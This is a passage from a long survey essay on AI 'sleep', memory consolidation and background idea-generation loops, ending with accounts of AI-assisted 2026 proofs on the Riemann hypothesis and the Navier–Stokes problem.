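Lee and colleagues train the model through the whole cycle, so it learns to store what later answers will require. With N = 1, the model is an ordinary hybrid.

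They tried the method on three tasks. In the first, the model saw a row of cells and, after the cache was empty, had to give the row's state after 32 steps of a fixed rule. In the second, the model read the links between up to 75 points in a ring, with the links in random order and spread over four windows. It then had to name the point k steps after a given one. The third task was arithmetic word problems, padded with distracting text and longer than the window. For the word problems, the team adapted two existing models, Jet-Nemotron 2B and Ouro 1.4B.

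| Task | Model | Accuracy with one pass | Accuracy with more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of cells, 32 steps | Small model trained from scratch | about 10% | above 30% (three or four passes) |
| Word problems, 6 operations | Jet-Nemotron 2B | 74.2% | 81.2% (six passes) |
| Word problems, 8 operations | Jet-Nemotron 2B | 35.1% | 38.8% (six passes) |
| Word problems, 6 operations | Ouro 1.4B | 41.9% | 61.5% (four passes) |
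| Word problems, 8 operations | Ouro 1.4B | 21.0% | 27.2% (four passes) |

On the ring task, the model with one pass made little progress on questions of four or more steps, and only the model with four passes began to learn the 16-step questions.

A model with more passes also does more computation, so we can't tell from these gains whether an interruption helps. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to N. On the word problems, the models saw the question before the text, so they could store what was relevant to it. They also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a chain of thought might have helped as much as sleep did. Still, the experiments establish that a model can benefit later from working on material before losing access to it, and simple storage would not provide that benefit.

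A follow-up, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to ordinary transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters. These models kept their whole context and used the extra passes to refine the cache. On unfamiliar code, models with two and four passes predicted the text as well as the baseline did with 2.10 and 2.39 times as much context, respectively. They did worse than the baseline in the first window, before they had slept. Sleep added less than 3% to total generation time with one extra pass and 8% with three.

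### Working on stored text before anyone asks

Most deployed systems do their work between sessions on text and leave the weights alone. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had models study background material before they saw a question about it. Normally, a model receives a context c and a question q together and reasons with a budget B to reach an answer a:

T_B(q, c) → a

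With sleep-time compute, the model first rewrites the context as c′, adding inferences that a user might need, and later answers with a smaller budget b:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into a background and a question. When models were given a rewritten version of the background, they matched the accuracy of the ordinary method with about a fifth of the computation at answer time. The benefit was greatest for questions that were easy to predict from the background. On the simpler problems, the ordinary method was slightly better when the computation budget was large, perhaps because the rewritten background contained irrelevant inferences.

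The fivefold saving doesn't count the work done in advance. With that work included, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 when ten questions shared the same background. That figure assumes that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. Under the working definition of incubation, this is deliberation done early, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the gap itself helped.

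In May 2026, Anthropic released a similar feature, called "dreaming", as a research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a background job reads an agent's memory and the transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new memory. It merges duplicates, adds patterns it has found, and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. That usually works for a customer's address, but a scientist's latest result may be the mistaken one. The job leaves the old memory untouched, so developers can reject the new version. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, reported that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. Anthropic's announcement does not give the starting rate or compare dreaming with memory alone.

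### When rewriting makes memory worse

The most careful comparison of these methods, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found that frequent rewriting damages a memory. It tested GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. After each puzzle, the model received the correct solution and rewrote its stored lessons. On 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory, its accuracy fell to 53% after ten rounds. When it instead wrote the lessons in one go from all the solutions, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

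The fall from 100% somewhat overstates the harm, because the puzzles were chosen from those the model had already solved, and some of those successes were lucky. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten full runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting the memory. With the rewritten memory, the model failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs, though it had solved each of them at least once without memory. Bad notes can therefore keep a model from finding solutions that it would reach through repeated fresh attempts.

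To find the cause, the team changed what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| Method of updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Some of the loss came from editing, some from the influence of old lessons on new ones, and some from the initial summarising. Scores also declined for agents with full control of their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58%, and was at 48% after 400 steps. It was still above its score without memory, although the paper describes every model as ending at or below its starting level. Raw records don't always work better than written lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated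 apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of them with one method of writing lessons and at most 70% with raw records.

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) found that rewriting an agent's memory every night improved its recall under a strict limit on memory size. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each 130,000 tokens long. It answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly with the nightly rewrite, and 14% when the memory simply kept the most recent messages that fitted. This is compatible with the earlier findings because Zou's agent had to discard most of what it saw, while the agents of Zhang, Lin and colleagues could keep complete records. Zou also tested recall of facts, which are easier to preserve in a summary than the conditions under which a problem-solving method works.

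Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop called error reproduction, in which an agent follows a wrong rule, the system records what the agent did, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record. The evidence for this loop is an association between earlier and later lessons, which is weaker than an experiment. The paper also compares types of memory directly, using three models on three sets of tasks. Retrieving raw records beat retrieving stored lessons in seven of the nine combinations and nearly tied in the other two. The paper's own method, which writes lessons for one task and then discards them, was best in seven of the nine.

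### An early error in a two-week project

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes in detail a research project that depended on notes. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles from electron–positron collisions. The calculation was meant to correct the theory's prediction near a kink where the usual approximations fail. Schwartz gave only written instructions and never edited a file.

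Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 helped draw up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote the results of each task to a separate file and wrote a summary for each stage. Before starting a new task, it read its previous summary. After three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional.

The central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later calculations depended on it. Before each new section of the draft, Schwartz had Claude compare the text with its notes. This often turned up formulas that did not match, but it could not catch a mistake that appeared in both. Claude never found the error on its own, and Schwartz also missed it at first and then needed hours to confirm it. After Schwartz told it to derive that part again from first principles, Claude corrected the formula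 and recalculated the results that depended on it. Deleting only the wrong line from the notes would have left those results wrong.

Mishra-Sharma's project was better protected because Claude could compare its program with an established one. The two programs' main outputs eventually agreed to within 1%. But for a while Claude tested only one set of physical parameters, so a note that all tests had passed would have given false confidence about other sets. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes linking each stored lesson to the evidence for it. If the agent in Schwartz's project had followed such a link, it might have found that the formula came from another system.

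### New ideas or old ones?

Better memory can let an agent finish work it would otherwise abandon or repeat, and the finished work may be new. Schwartz's paper, for example, contains a new theorem. But the notes mainly kept the calculation organized, and the decisive correction came from a person's objection and a fresh derivation.

Zou tested whether reworking memory could do more than preserve it. In 2021, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that dreams distort the day's experience to stop the brain from learning it too literally, which should help people in new situations. Zou altered between 5% and 40% of the messages before each nightly rewrite. Some altered messages contained plausible false details, and others contained passages from *Moby-Dick*. Neither kind of distortion helped the agent apply what it knew about a user to new tasks. The agent left out the *Moby-Dick* text but stored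 the false details as fact. When 40% of messages contained false details, recall fell from 76% to 60%. The test was small, with 12 facts in each of three histories, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a related problem with lessons drawn from similar puzzles. The agent still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A memory that keeps presenting the same interpretation could add to the fixation that models already show. In *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, Vasilaki (2025) suggests carrying forward an unresolved question or contrast instead of whatever is most relevant to the topic. The proposal has no experimental results, though it resembles Poincaré's view that conscious work prepares the right ideas to combine.

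Of the methods here, Behrouz and colleagues' dreaming stage comes closest to producing new combinations of knowledge. While generating practice material, the model activates randomly chosen parts of its network so that unrelated knowledge can mix. Their tests measured how well the model learned facts, handled long texts and adapted to new tasks, but not whether the mixing produced any worthwhile ideas.

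## Can a system find new ideas by combining what it knows in the background?

Most consolidation methods aim to preserve what a system already knows. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen (2025) proposed a background process meant only to find new ideas. Gwern asked why language models had not made a breakthrough despite knowing so much. AI-made proofs in mathematics made that premise outdated in 2026. Gwern suggested that models lack anything like the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that becomes active when a person isn't concentrating on a task. Gwern speculated that the resting brain keeps pairing memories and brings a pair to awareness only when the result is interesting.

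For a language model, the proposal is a loop:

1. The scaffold picks two notes at random from a store of facts, documents and earlier ideas.
2. A generator model looks for a non-obvious link between them, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The scaffold adds high-scoring results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other notes.

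The critic takes the place of Poincaré's sense of elegance. Gwern wrote sample prompts for the generator and the critic but reported no experiment. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which a model first answers a prompt with randomness turned off. A "dream" stage then explores stranger answers at high randomness, a judge extracts new ideas from them, and the first model rewrites the chosen idea clearly. Unlike Gwern's proposed loop, this pipeline needs a user's prompt.

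### The supply of combinations

Gwern expects the loop to keep producing ideas because each good one can combine with everything else in the store, and cites the economist Charles Jones in support. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) treated ideas as recipes made from existing ingredients. The number of possible recipes grows extremely fast as ingredients are added. A child's chemistry set, for example, allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe (Jones's slides, 2022). Jones showed that this growth can sustain exponential economic growth even if very good recipes are extremely rare.

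As a simple example, suppose the chance that a recipe is worth more than x is e^(−x). The best of N recipes is then worth about ln N, so doubling the number of recipes adds only a small fixed amount. But n ingredients allow 2^n recipes, and the best of those is worth about n × ln 2 (0.69n), so with ten times as many ingredients, the best recipe is worth about ten times as much.

Gwern's loop combines only two notes at a time, which makes the growth much slower. With n notes there are about n²/2 pairs, so in the same example, going from 10,000 notes to 100,000 raises the value of the best pair from about 17.7 to 22.3, an increase of only about a quarter. Gwern argues that larger combinations build up in steps, because the loop stores a good pair and can later combine it with a third note. This works only if the pair already looks good without the third note. Gwern suspects that ideas with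 no interesting intermediate step are too rare to be worth searching for.

### How accurate does the critic have to be?

The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to generate, as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. Puns are easy to judge because a pun is funny if people laugh at it. But the value of a research idea usually depends on an experiment that nobody has done yet, so a critic who only reads the idea has to guess. Even a proof checker, which can verify that a theorem is true, can't determine whether it is interesting.

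How much this matters depends on how rare good ideas are. A store of 10,000 notes contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If one pair in a million leads to something valuable, there are about 50 valuable ideas to find. A critic that wrongly passes 1% of the rest will add about 500,000 false finds. In general, if a fraction p of ideas are valuable and the critic passes a fraction r of the valuable ones and a fraction f of the others, then the share of passed ideas that are valuable is

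rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table assumes that the critic catches all 50 valuable ideas and that a person needs ten minutes to check each idea it passes.

| Worthless ideas that the critic passes | False finds | Valuable share of what it passes | Time for a person to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 83,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8,300 hours |
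| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 840 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 17 hours |

For half of the finds to be real, the critic's error rate has to be about as low as the rate of valuable ideas. Running several critics in a row can lower the error rate, but critics built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, three critics that each pass 1% of worthless ideas would together pass one in a million. Each extra critic also rejects some valuable ideas. If each of the three passes 80% of the valuable ideas, only about 26 of the 50 survive.

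False finds do further damage because the loop adds them to the store. With a 1% error rate, a million pairs would yield about one valuable idea and 10,000 false ones, so half of the notes would be false after the loop had tried 2% of all possible pairs. Gwern called the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asked whether an outside authority should review ideas before the system saves them. A search through millions of candidates tends to find ideas that the critic wrongly accepts.

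A fast and reliable test would remove most of the problem. If each of the 500,000 false finds were a computer program that took a minute to test, a hundred machines could test them all in three and a half days. If each needed a week in a laboratory, one laboratory would take about 9,600 years.

This also affects what the loop would cost. Gwern guessed from a loose comparison with the brain that daydreaming would take at most about 20 times as much computation as ordinary use, but also suggested that a good solution might cost a hundred times as much as the model's usual answer. Few users would pay that, so Gwern expected developers to run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results. Gwern didn't base either figure on the number of pairs. If each pair used 2,000 tokens at a dollar per million tokens, trying all 50 million would cost $100,000, or $2,000 for each valuable idea.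 The $100,000 is far less than 83,000 hours of a person's time would cost, which suggests that the main expense would be sorting the ideas, at least while critics are poor.

### Evolutionary search, where a program is the critic

Some systems already run a similar loop with a real test in place of the critic. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for computer programs that solve a given problem. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch keeps a database of programs and puts high-scoring ones into a language model's prompt. The model writes a new program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the database stores it for later rounds. In 2025, AlphaEvolve extended the method to open mathematical problems and to improving the software and hardware that computing depends on.

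The archive serves as memory in these systems. It usually consists of several "islands", populations of programs that evolve separately so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, occasionally moves programs between islands and keeps the best program of each type as well as the best overall. Its prompts contain a parent program to improve and other programs as inspiration, much as Gwern's loop presents two notes. ShinkaEvolve also rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones. By default, the model in these systems writes each candidate in a single call, without running anything. *AgenticEvolve* instead uses a persistent agent that can experiment before it submits a program.

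These systems have a narrower task than the daydreaming loop because a person chooses the problem and writes the evaluator. The advantage is that an idea has to work on the tests before it scores well, though the tests can still mislead. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) found several times that programs ranked differently on new validation problems than they had during the search.

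It's also unclear how much the archive contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared evolutionary systems with two simple methods. One sampled many programs independently and kept the best, and the other wrote new programs after seeing some earlier ones that ran successfully. With equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting. Changing the space of programs to search made more difference than changing the search method. The least-squares study split a budget of 200 candidates into one, two, five or ten separate ShinkaEvolve runs. On its most numerically delicate task, all four splits did about equally well, and the best were one unbroken run and ten short ones, so neither a long memory nor frequent fresh starts had a clear advantage there.

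In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that such systems deserve credit for their ideas. He compares a model with a verifier to a random number generator attached to a program that checks for primes. The comparison leaves out how often each generator succeeds. About one in 230 random 100-digit numbers is prime, but a random string of characters is almost never a working program, let alone a better one than people have written. Much of the system's success therefore comes from the model guessing far better than chance, even if the verifier selects which guesses to keep.

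### Two experiments on generating ideas

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, studied what happens when a model keeps generating text from its own output. The experiment used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each model started from a single sentence, such as one about a town with two clocks, and continued for 4,500 tokens. Ono Filho repeated this with ten opening sentences under 24 conditions. Some conditions had a penalty for repeating recent words, and in some the software also inserted the start of a sentence on a new subject at regular intervals. Claude Opus 5 then rated short passages on a scale of 0 to 10.

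| Condition (main model) | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty and a paragraph break every 300 tokens | 1.47 | 0.97 | 4.50 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 300 tokens | 2.90 | 2.40 | 6.40 |
| Same, with the earlier text cleared except for the opening sentence | 3.75 | 3.30 | 6.87 |

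Switching to a new subject helped and clearing the old text helped further, but a break alone had no effect. This fits the view that interruptions help a model by changing its context. Using a monitor to choose when to interrupt did no better on surprise than using a simple timer.

Ono Filho then found that much of the apparent improvement in connection came from copying. The software inserted the same four sentences in rotation, and when one reappeared, the model often copied what it had written after it the previous time. Opus, which saw only the preceding 600 tokens, scored the copies as surprising and well connected. With copied passages excluded, a new subject every 150 tokens raised surprise by 1.19 points over the penalty alone. It raised connection by 0.71 points, compared with 2.37 when the copies were included. A preregistered repeat with ten new opening sentences confirmed the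 gain in surprise. But when Opus read the whole texts, no condition scored above 2.5 for surprise, coherence, development or the joining of earlier ideas.

Those scores measure judged creativity in prose, and the human check on them was limited. Three readers agreed moderately with Opus about surprise, but they did not rate connection. The passages they rated came from an earlier version of the study and could include the inserted sentences. Ono Filho also ran a test with a verifier, in which the model wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. Inserting suggestions for a new angle raised the number of distinct working rules from 1.8 to 5.1 per run, but the best rule was no better than without them and rarely beat a standard method.

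Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, measured working results more directly. They gave five language models 12 scientific tasks, among them planning spacecraft routes and finding genes with a spatial pattern. Their main idea was to tell a model less about the task while it was thinking of a method, so that it would not settle on a familiar one. The full description came back when the model wrote the code. They scored each proposal as

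creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is how likely the same model is to propose the idea again, u is how well the code performs when run, and v is how strongly existing knowledge suggests that the idea will work. Only u comes from a real test. A language model grouped similar proposals to estimate p, and another scored v. An idea that has already been published can count as original if the model rarely proposes it.

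With limited information, the top 1% of proposals had an average creativity of 0.530, compared with 0.462 for the same prompt with the full description. Average non-obviousness across all proposals rose from 0.609 to 0.713. The usefulness of the top proposals rose only from 0.524 to 0.571, with standard errors of about 0.04, so the evidence that the methods were better is weaker than the evidence that they were more unusual. Five human experts, who didn't know where the proposals came from, also rated the limited-information proposals higher for non-obviousness, at 3.64 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for those from a prompt asking for analogies.

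Xu and colleagues also trained a critic on the measured results of 40,733 earlier proposals for the same tasks. When it discarded half of a new set, it kept 82% of the proposals in the top 5% for usefulness. Models that were only prompted to judge the proposals did worse, even with examples of earlier results. The trained critic can save a lot of testing, but it is far from accurate enough for the daydreaming loop. It also kept about 48% of the other proposals, so the share of top proposals rose only from 5% to 8.2%. A stricter cut-off would remove more poor ideas but also lose more good ones. A critic also couldn't be trained this way for a problem that nobody has worked on, because there would be no earlier results to learn from.

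Adding both methods to an existing search system, SimpleTES, improved its final score on all five tasks. On the gene task, the score rose from 0.906 to 0.918, while the best established method scored 0.853. On detecting anomalies in data, it rose from 0.629 to 0.679, while the best established method scored 0.491. The winning anomaly detector uses an idea from superconductivity to combine two scores that often disagree. Working programs that beat existing ones on a benchmark are much stronger evidence than a judge's rating. It is less clear that the distant analogy caused the improvement, because the detector also combines several standard statistical methods.

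Variety can also come from the prompt. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* found that independent sessions with a model produce less varied product ideas than independent people do, because every session draws on the same pool of knowledge. Giving each session the persona of a different ordinary person made ideas more varied across sessions, though the ideas within each session then kept more closely to one theme. When the model also had to draft short titles and make them more distinct, its ideas became more varied than people's. Random notes in Gwern's loop might increase variety in the same way, but if none of the additional ideas are good, they only give the critic more work.

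### Can a model reach a new hypothesis at all?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that recombination and testing will not be enough for some discoveries. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference: induction infers a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally incapable of the abductive "jump" to new axioms.

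The main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which nineteenth-century scientists had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced the new axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. According to Zahavy, they came from imagining physical experience. A person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity, and a person in an accelerating elevator in space would feel something just like gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy argues that language models can't make this step because they have no experience of the physical world, only words about it, and suggests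 that they may need simulated worlds in which they can act. Zahavy thinks the objection also applies to AlphaEvolve, because it depends on a score that guides it toward better answers.

Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. The proposal about simulated worlds also applies only to the physical sciences, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it.

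The claim about physical experience has attracted the best replies. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete units. They say the idea came from a contradiction in the mathematics and needed no bodily intuition. This history is oversimplified, because Planck was also trying to explain new measurements that contradicted an earlier formula, but the example still counts against a general need for embodiment. They also cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a mostly deductive route from quantum field theory. Einstein's elevator thought experiment was therefore not essential, but Feynman had physics that did not exist in 1915 and knew which equations to look for.

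Balani and Panda nevertheless agree that models can't jump. They think a scientist abandons a rule when keeping it becomes too great a burden, and that a model with fixed weights bears no such burden. This seems a weak objection to a whole search system, which can discard a failed idea even if the model's weights never change.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, describes a possible counterexample to the claim that a system without a body can never perform "identity abduction", the discovery that two separately developed structures are the same thing. A model received a diagram from the theory of gravitational waves and proposed that the mathematical structure at its centre was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. It then verified the match. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim, but it doesn't show how often such attempts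 succeed, and Farmer does not present it as evidence of general ability.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether models can abandon the most natural answer to a problem. In the simplest problem, a model must fill in the missing middle of a small mathematical structure. The natural choice has one element, but added constraints rule it out and leave only an answer with three elements, one of which stays fixed while the other two swap places. On a larger version of this problem, three models gave the right answer in 159 of 162 trials. This is good evidence that they can drop a default when the instructions exclude it. Einstein had no such instructions, and Shi and colleagues say they have not tested whether a model can propose the constraints itself.

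Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's principle may be an identity of Farmer's kind. If so, the daydreaming loop could in principle draw a note on gravity and a note on acceleration, and propose that gravity and acceleration are the same. Scoring that idea would be harder, because in 1907 no measurement favoured it over Newton's theory, and Einstein needed eight more years to find the equations. A critic would have had to pick it out from many equally bold ideas that led nowhere.

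*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes directly testing whether a system can make the jump to a new idea. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough and give the system only the knowledge available before it. Willison describes a model that provides some of the groundwork, with 13 billion parameters and training text from before 1931. Its developers cite a question from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, about whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity. A fair test would have to limit the number of theories the system could submit, because graders who already know the answer could pick it out from thousands of wrong ones.

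## Have long-running AI systems made discoveries, and was incubation the cause?

In early 2025, it was still reasonable to doubt that a language model had ever produced an important new idea. Educating Silicon and Gwern both wrote that year about what language models might be missing.

AI systems ended that doubt between August and December 2026, when they helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as recently as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the hypothesis to remain open until the 2040s. A week before the proof, their forecast was still 2035.

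Several of these systems worked for days or in very large teams, so they show what extended deliberation can achieve. We don't know whether incubation helped, because nobody has reported giving a system the same total computation without the interruptions. Some of the records contain a good deal of evidence about the other possible causes: longer reasoning, parallel attempts, memory, recombination and the ideas of the people involved.

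### Claude's bound on the zeros of the zeta function

The best-documented case, also one of the smaller results, concerns the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of them lie on the line. The previous best figure was 41.6%.

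Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each work on part of a task. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Anthropic describes Sumner's input as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", but the resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, credits Sumner with having "guided the investigation". In one example of this guidance, recorded in Anthropic's annotated log *How the one-half result was found* (2026), Sumner picked one of the options Claude had offered and asked for "more ideas and directions". Claude then proposed seven and launched four.

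One of the four grew out of an earlier failure. A subagent called R4 had found no workable approach, but it had reported that a certain mathematical object had negative parts where a proof of the hypothesis would need it to have none. Claude suggested counting the negative parts, since each pair of zeros off the line should contribute exactly one. It gave this job to a new subagent, E2, which started with a fresh context and read the files of three earlier subagents. E2 wrote nothing for 32 minutes, then began writing and soon showed that the count was zero in every range it could compute. An hour and a half later, after another long period without writing, it wrote out a different argument all at once.

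The new argument counts the positive parts. The object is a quadratic form, which has a set of positive and negative eigenvalues. Each zero on the line contributes one positive eigenvalue, and each pair off the line contributes one positive and one negative. The primes alone determine the sum of the eigenvalues, S₁, and the sum of their squares, S₂. If S₁ is positive, the number of positive eigenvalues n₊ must satisfy

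n₊ ≥ S₁² / S₂

E2 predicted that this would make n₊ at least about three-quarters of the number of zeros. Suppose there are 100 zeros, of which x are on the line. The others form (100 − x)/2 pairs, so there are at most x + (100 − x)/2 positive eigenvalues. For that to reach 75, x must be at least 50, so at least half of the zeros would be on the line. A second run the next morning raised this lower bound from half to two-thirds.

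E2 was engaged in extended deliberation during the gaps in its log, whereas Poincaré was taking a break from his work when an insight came to him as he boarded an omnibus. Anthropic attributes the gaps to thinking based on a rough trace of the reasoning's length, because the export omits the text.

The fresh context is a better candidate for incubation. E2 had R4's notes without the rest of R4's context, and it decided that R4's conclusion concerned the wrong operator. This resembles the selective forgetting Simon described. But E2 also had a new assignment and its own compute budget. To isolate the effect of the fresh context, Anthropic would have had to give R4 the same assignment and budget in its old context.

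The log is better evidence for recombination. The published proof combines a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot and three colleagues. E2 never used the network, and according to Anthropic's notes on the log, the files it read contained no argument of the kind it found. If so, the mathematics it needed came from its weights. But Claude wrote those notes, so they are not an independent account.

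Parallel attempts also contributed. Anthropic's list of abandoned routes includes the other three directions Claude launched that evening. One of them produced a theorem that the final proof did not need.

A daydreaming loop whose critic scored ideas by first impressions might well have discarded E2's result. When E2 listed the ways the result could be wrong, it put "Too strong to be new" first. The Claude instance in charge replied, "my prior is that it's wrong," but sent the argument to other subagents to referee. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the finished paper, and Claude and another employee wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

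### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, this was one of six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Such a proof counts as an answer under the official rules.

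OpenAI launched the effort on September 1 with an internal model, and it went roughly as follows:

1. Staff divided agents into groups that could exchange messages internally. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, two asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a disproof.
2. A group of nearly 100 agents, working on a simpler question, found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. This took about 50 hours.
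3. Staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them.
5. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

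Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The true figure is probably lower, because some agents joined partway through. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is at least 148,000 per agent-hour, or 41 per second, so they can't have spent much time idle.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

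No agent worked on the problem for longer than 88 hours, so the hundred agent-years were most like the work of an enormous research team over four days without sleep. Someone who returns to a problem over many years can build each idea on the one before, forget dead ends, and learn unrelated things that turn out to matter. Adding agents lets a group pursue thousands of chains of ideas at once and keep the best, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain that fits into 88 hours. The formula for repeated sampling doesn't apply directly either, because it assumes independent attempts and the agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, about three per agent-hour.

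OpenAI's account does not separate the possible causes. During the run, the agents received more computation, the solution to a related problem, summaries of other groups' work and new weights, and staff decided when most of this happened. Passing on the Euler solution looks like an important step, and gathering insights from each group is a form of consolidation, but OpenAI describes no comparable group that went without these steps.

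### Where did the Navier–Stokes method come from?

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems, in a collaboration they describe as personal. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained in a post on September 8. The method repeatedly adds small, localized ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies each new ripple exponentially, until it dominates the flow just as the next one is added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work only with a rough outside force. With a great deal of help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge made it work for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

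Scientific American reports that they worked on this for about a year and made slow progress until August 15. Many stories of incubation describe a long struggle followed by a sudden advance. But no one has reported that the two set the problem aside for long, and AI developers released much stronger models during that year.

OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. The rumours had grown into a claim that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force. He says that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen that route, that almost nobody else was pursuing it, and that a model given only the problem would not settle on it within days. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, and says he got no answer.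 He has not accused the company of using them.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, OpenAI said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule it out. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reported a firmer denial, in which OpenAI said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough.

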